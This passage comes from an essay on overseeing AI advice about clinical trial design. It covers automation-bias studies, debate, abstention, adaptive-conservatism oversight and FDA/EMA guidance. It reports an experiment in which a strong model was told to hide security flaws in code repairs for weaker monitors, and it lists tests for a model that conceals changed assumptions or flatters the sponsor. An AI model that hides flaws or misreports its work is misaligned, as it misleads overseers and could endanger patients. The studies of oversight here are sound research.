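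| Junior supervisors with specialist scorers | 150 cases | Training raises the juniors' approval but not the specialists' scores |
| Ruled-out options | 100 unsettled requests | The model recommends a design that the whole panel rejects as unsafe, for a reason others can check |
| Pairs with one version made worse | 100 pairs, in both orders | The model often prefers the worse version, or does so mainly when the sponsor likes it |
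| Impossible requests | 50 requests | The model changes an assumption to make the trial look feasible and does not say so |
| Unpublished results | 350 questions, each from a different trial | The model does no better than logistic regression or than its own forecasts with the drug hidden |

About 350 questions would be enough to distinguish a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, and somewhat fewer may be enough if both answer the same questions. The comparison with logistic regression matters because average success rates are easy to beat. Doane (2025), in *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D*, used BioBERT, a small and now very old language model, and got a squared error 40% lower than that of industry benchmarks.

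A failed test need not rule out every use of a model. A model that fails only the forecasting test should not supply assumed treatment effects, but it could still check protocols for mistakes. An unsafe recommendation or a concealed change to an assumption, however, should stop deployment altogether, because either one casts doubt on all of the model's other output.

A model that passes its tests should next run silently. It makes recommendations on live requests, but nobody acts on them until the developer has compared them with the experts' decisions. McKinney and colleagues place this stage between tests on old data and a randomised comparison with ordinary practice. A new version of the model has to start again from the first test.

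Passing would justify different uses for different decisions. For dose-finding, the sponsor would have evidence from labelled cases close to its own. For the endpoint, the sponsor would know only that the model avoids options experts can already rule out. That is a reason to let the model draw up a shortlist but leave the final choice to people.

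## Overseeing recommendations in use

Suppose the model passes its tests and the sponsor asks it for a full design. It recommends a time-to-event method to find the dose, then a comparison with the standard treatment in 320 patients, half on each treatment. The endpoint is tumour shrinkage, and the sample size assumes response rates of 45% and 30%. The model attaches its simulations and cites four earlier trials. Several groups will look at this design before or during the trial, but each can check only some of it. The parts that none of them can check are largely those for which the developer had no labels.

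### One design, five reviewers

The sponsor's statistician can check the most. They can recalculate the 160 patients per arm, rerun the simulations with other rates of side effects, and read the four cited trials to see whether they support what the model wrote. They can show how much the recommendation depends on the 45%, but they cannot tell whether the drug will achieve it.

The sponsor's managers know how the drug behaved in the laboratory and how quickly their hospitals have recruited patients before, so they can test the model's recruitment forecast against experience. They also want the trial to go ahead, so they are poor judges of optimistic assumptions.

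An ethics committee decides whether the risks to patients are acceptable and whether the consent form describes them honestly. It can require 42 days of observation for late side effects. The Dutch committee's record suggests that an ethics committee would probably catch a calculation error but accept the assumed treatment effect.

The regulator can compare the design with its guidance and with unpublished results from other companies' drugs. This gives it a much larger advantage with a familiar type of drug than with a new one.

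A safety monitoring board is a group of independent experts who see the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. It is the only reviewer with evidence from the trial itself, and that evidence builds up slowly. If the tablet causes a severe late side effect in 10% of patients, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of the first 20 patients to complete observation will have had it. After 40 patients, the chance is about 1.5%.

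| Reviewer | Can verify | Must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | Arithmetic, simulations, what the cited trials found | The assumed effect; whether the simulated scenarios are realistic |
| Sponsor | Recruitment record, budget, laboratory data | That the endpoint will persuade doctors and regulators |
| Ethics committee | Limits on patient risk, the consent form | Most of the statistics |
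| Regulator | Agreement with guidance, results from similar drugs | Forecasts for a new type of drug |
| Safety monitoring board | Harm that has already appeared in the trial | That the trial is asking the right question |

### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Most of the evidence on how experts treat AI advice comes from doctors making diagnoses, so applying it to trial review is an inference. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and overlook evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained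 deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after adjustment. Since only half of their recommendations contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points.

Experience only partly protects experts from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A trial-design model could build trust in the same way without anyone intending it, since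 a statistician who has seen it get 50 sample sizes right may be less inclined to question the endpoint it recommends.

Citations are an obvious safeguard, but they have a similar weakness. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the doctor had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, doctors who thought none of the sources supported the AI kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought at least one source did. The numbers are small, and the AI's better-supported mistakes may have been more plausible anyway. Still, the sponsor's reviewers should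 be wary of citations, because almost every reasonable endpoint has a precedent that a model can cite.

Explanations don't reliably protect people from biased recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the system added visual explanations. According to another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. If that holds for trial design, reviewers will defer most on the endpoint, where their own judgement is the only check.

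Some results are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists lost accuracy after AI advice in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). One reason is that the tool was wrong only 120 times. Twelve observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the tool's mistakes, or one for every ten wrong predictions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary clinics in which software could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

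Reviewers also reject good advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study of 101 American doctors who wrote management plans for real consultation cases. Doctors with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans, but they often left out its valuable recommendations and scored below many AI systems working alone. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find people overriding algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do this most. In trial design, a statistician who approves a bad endpoint might also reject a good but unfamiliar dose.

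Wu and colleagues also tested AI systems without doctors and found that more than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions. A reviewer who goes through a protocol line by line can easily overlook what isn't there, such as a plan for patients who stop taking the tablet because of mild but persistent side effects.

One sensible precaution is to have reviewers write down their own choice of endpoint and assumed effect before they see the model's. This records any disagreements with the model, which are the points most worth rechecking. It need not reduce accuracy much, since *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which doctors improved with AI whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

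### Splitting a recommendation into claims

Reviewers might do better if the model had to break its recommendation into claims they could check one at a time. When models worked through the dose-finding tree one question at a time, experts could find exactly which answer was wrong.

The case for tumour shrinkage as the endpoint might consist of five claims:

- Scans can measure shrinkage within the planned length of the trial.
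- The four cited trials used this endpoint.
- In those trials, the drugs that shrank more tumours also lengthened lives.
- The same will be true of the sponsor's drug.
- An earlier answer is worth some extra uncertainty about survival.

A reviewer can look up the facts about scans and past trials, but the claim about the sponsor's drug is a forecast and the claim about an earlier answer is a value judgement. Splitting the recommendation makes the difficulty easier to see but does not remove it. Bowkis and colleagues object more generally that existing oversight methods assume one person can judge each part correctly, whereas experts will probably still disagree about some parts. They think splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and consider it an open question how often that is true in AI safety research. It is probably true for the sponsor, because arguing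 about one forecast is easier than arguing about an entire protocol.

Combining the parts is harder. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that shrinkage predicts longer life for this kind of drug. The model cites three studies, and each was three times as likely to report its result if the prediction holds as if it doesn't. If the studies are independent, the odds rise to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If all three analysed the same patients, they count as one study, and the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. A reviewer who checked each citation separately would find nothing wrong and could still be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain judgements whose errors are related.

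### Debate and abstention

In a debate, one model would defend tumour shrinkage and another would attack it. The attacker only has to show that one claim the design depends on is weak, so the judge may not need to assess the rest. The attacker would be very useful if it found that the three studies shared the same patients. Debate would help less if the dispute depended on whether a new drug will behave like older ones, because the judge would still have to make that forecast. If both debaters are copies of one model, both may miss a mistake the model tends to make.

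A model could also abstain when its confidence is low. Suppose 20 of its 100 recommendations are flawed and it abstains on 30, including 12 of the flawed ones. The other 70 contain 8 flawed recommendations, so the error rate falls from 20% to 11%. If it abstained on 30 at random, the rate would stay at about 20%. Abstention therefore lowers the error rate only if the model's confidence tends to be lower where its recommendations are flawed. McKinney and colleagues cite studies which found language models overconfident, and Wu and colleagues say that models can't reliably signal the limits of their knowledge. A model that has learned an outdated habit from old trials will probably be confident about it. Abstention can still direct reviewers' time to the low-confidence cases, as long as nobody treats the rest as safe.

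### Conservatism that adjusts to results

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, offer a method with a mathematical guarantee. A strong model proposes several options, and weaker overseers score each one. The system also has a safe default. It picks the option with the highest value of

U − λ × Σ|qᵢ(option) − qᵢ(default)|,

where U is how good the strong model thinks the option is, qᵢ is the score from overseer *i*, and λ is the current level of caution. The overseers don't have to agree on what is best. An option loses points whenever their scores for it differ from their scores for the default.

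After each decision, the system observes a loss, here 1 for harm and 0 for none, and updates its caution:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α),

where α is the rate of harm that the user will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose a bold option has U = 0.9, the default has U = 0.5, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by 0.8 in total. At λ = 0.4, the bold option is worth 0.9 − 0.32 = 0.58, so the system chooses it. If it causes harm, with η = 0.3 and α = 5%, λ rises by 0.285. The same option would then be worth only about 0.35, and the system would choose the default. Each harmless decision lowers λ by 0.015, so it takes 19 of them to undo the effect of one failure.

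Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three versions of each repair, and about half the time the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough version. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each version in ten reviews, and the least thorough version was the default.

| Rule for choosing a repair | Repairs with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
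|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough version | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| The method, with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |

The method hit its target almost exactly, but it solved only a few more problems than the default did.

Oversight during use is poorly suited to the sponsor's biggest decisions. It depends on observing harm, but nobody will observe that a different endpoint would have been better, so a bad choice would go unnoticed. It also needs a harmless default, but copying the usual design could give patients too high a dose, and cancelling the trial could deprive them of a good drug.

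Delay weakens the guarantee too. If results arrive up to D decisions late, Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over N decisions is at most

α + [(λ* − λ₀)/η + D + 1] / N,

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ* is the level at which the system always chooses the default. Suppose a company makes ten designs a year, results take five years (so D = 50), and (λ* − λ₀)/η is 10. With α = 5%, the guarantee after 100 designs is that no more than 66% have caused harm. To bring this down to 11% would take 1,000 designs, or a century. Overman and Bayati themselves note that the method controls a long-run average and is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. It fits frequent decisions with quick results better, such as which routine questions about a protocol the model may answer without a person.

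### Twenty trials with one adviser

Reviewers see one design at a time, but a flaw in a popular model could affect many trials. Suppose 20 trials each have an independent 5% chance of a serious design flaw. The probability that ten or more are flawed is

Σ C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 10 to 20,

which is about 1 in 90 million. Now suppose all 20 sponsors rely on one model that has a 5% chance of a flaw that would spoil every design. The chance that ten or more trials are flawed is now 5%, because either all are flawed or none is. The expected number of flawed trials is one in both cases, so an average error rate would not reveal the difference.

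Independent review reduces the danger if reviewers are likely enough to catch the common flaw. If each trial's reviewers had a 50% chance of catching it, the chance of ten or more flawed trials would fall only to about 3%. With a 90% chance, it would fall to roughly 1 in 3 million. These figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful for people with the same training and guidance.

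Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be more correlated than human ones, because copies of a model share parameters, training data and training process. They also think AI errors may be harder for reviewers to spot, since the errors may not resemble human mistakes and reviewers may rush when there is so much AI work to check. They write about AI safety research, but their reasons apply equally well to trial protocols.

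Reviewers may also consult AI, and the FDA (2026) provides such tools to its employees. If the sponsor, the ethics committee and the regulator's staff all use models trained on the same trial records, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Using models from different developers would help somewhat, though their training data probably overlaps heavily.

### What the rules cover

The main American document is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a January 2025 draft that would not be binding even when final. It sets out seven steps. The sponsor defines the question the model will answer, defines the model's exact role, assesses the risk, plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for its role.

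Risk depends on the model's influence (how much its output counts relative to other evidence) and on the consequences of a wrong decision. In the FDA's example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In another example, a model checks how full drug vials are, and the factory also measures a sample from each batch. The separate measurement makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium. If a sponsor has a statistician sign off on AI design advice after seeing the model's answer, the experiments on automation bias suggest that this is a much weaker check than a separate measurement.

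It is unclear whether the FDA's draft guidance covers design advice. The draft applies to AI that produces information or data to support regulatory decisions about safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and internal efficiencies, such as drafting a submission, that don't affect patient safety or the reliability of a study's results. The choice of dose or endpoint affects both, so the exclusion for internal efficiencies is unlikely to apply. However, none of the draft's examples involves a model proposing a whole design. The most reasonable reading is that the draft covers a model's forecast or simulation if the sponsor submits it to justify the trial, but may not cover a suggestion that statisticians then justify from published evidence. The FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure to ask early.

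In either case, according to a footnote in the draft, uses of AI must comply with existing requirements, including those on informed consent, ethics boards and applications to begin a trial.

The draft's future is uncertain. In mid-2026 the FDA still called it a draft on its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, which also mentions more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans hard to predict. The FDA has also proposed a pilot programme on AI in early-phase trials, which could be directly relevant to dose-finding. Companies and academics have asked for clearer aims and specific measures of success, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.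 Searches for "artificial intelligence" may miss newer documents because the agency now writes "Super Intelligence" instead, following an executive order.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA jointly published ten principles in January 2026. Bleifer (2026), in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, describes them as a signal of future guidance rather than formal guidance. The EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) defines AI as technology used to "generate or analyse evidence" across a drug's life. Advice on trial design comes before the evidence exists, so a narrow reading of this definition would exclude it, while a broad reading would count it as part of generating evidence. The law firm Simmons & Simmons (2026), in *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles*, says that most uses of AI in a medicine's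 life cycle will not be subject to the European Union's requirements for high-risk AI systems. A sponsor in Europe or the United States could therefore take AI advice on an endpoint without clearly triggering any rule written for AI.

### When oversight can loosen

Experts can safely reduce oversight when they can judge each output. Suppose an AI system prescribes acne creams from a short list. A doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, doctors review those for the next 400 afterwards, and then they check a weekly sample. A doctor can tell from the patient's details whether the cream is suitable. If doctors found no mistakes in the first 500 prescriptions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of mistakes they can recognise would be about 0.6%.

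The sponsor could use similar stages for sample-size calculations and, more slowly, for dose-finding cases that the expert rules clearly cover, but it should not use them for endpoints. Five hundred approvals would show that reviewers seldom object to the model's endpoints, but not whether those endpoints are good. Reviewers who came to trust the model would object even less often. Oversight of endpoint choices should loosen only when a new kind of evidence appears, such as long-term results showing that tumour shrinkage predicts survival with this type of drug.

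### The comparison with human designers

Supporters of AI advice can reasonably reply that human designers have no reliable labels either. The planners of most of the Dutch trials were too optimistic, and cancer researchers long aimed for the highest tolerable dose. Human statisticians are still allowed to choose endpoints, even though nobody can verify their choices. The model should be judged by whether trials would be better with it than they are now, and quite possibly they would be.

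The medical evidence gives this reply some support. Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for individual AI systems. Refusing AI advice is not necessarily the cautious choice, particularly for a small company that would otherwise have no experienced trial statistician.

A sponsor could test the reply by having a panel look for serious flaws in human and AI designs without knowing which were which. If 20% of the human designs and 10% of the AI designs had such flaws, about 200 of each would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power. That is far more practical than waiting for hundreds of trials to finish. But the panel would count only the flaws it could recognise. It might also prefer designs that resemble its own, or designs from a model rewarded in training for pleasing people like the panel's members.

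The reply is weaker on shared errors. Human designers share habits too, as the long reliance on the maximum tolerated dose shows, so the calculation simplifies by treating its 20 trials as independent. Even so, habits differ between companies, hospitals and countries, and some try designs that others would reject, which lets the field learn by comparing results. If most sponsors took their designs from one model, the average trial might well improve, but there would be fewer unusual trials to reveal the model's errors.
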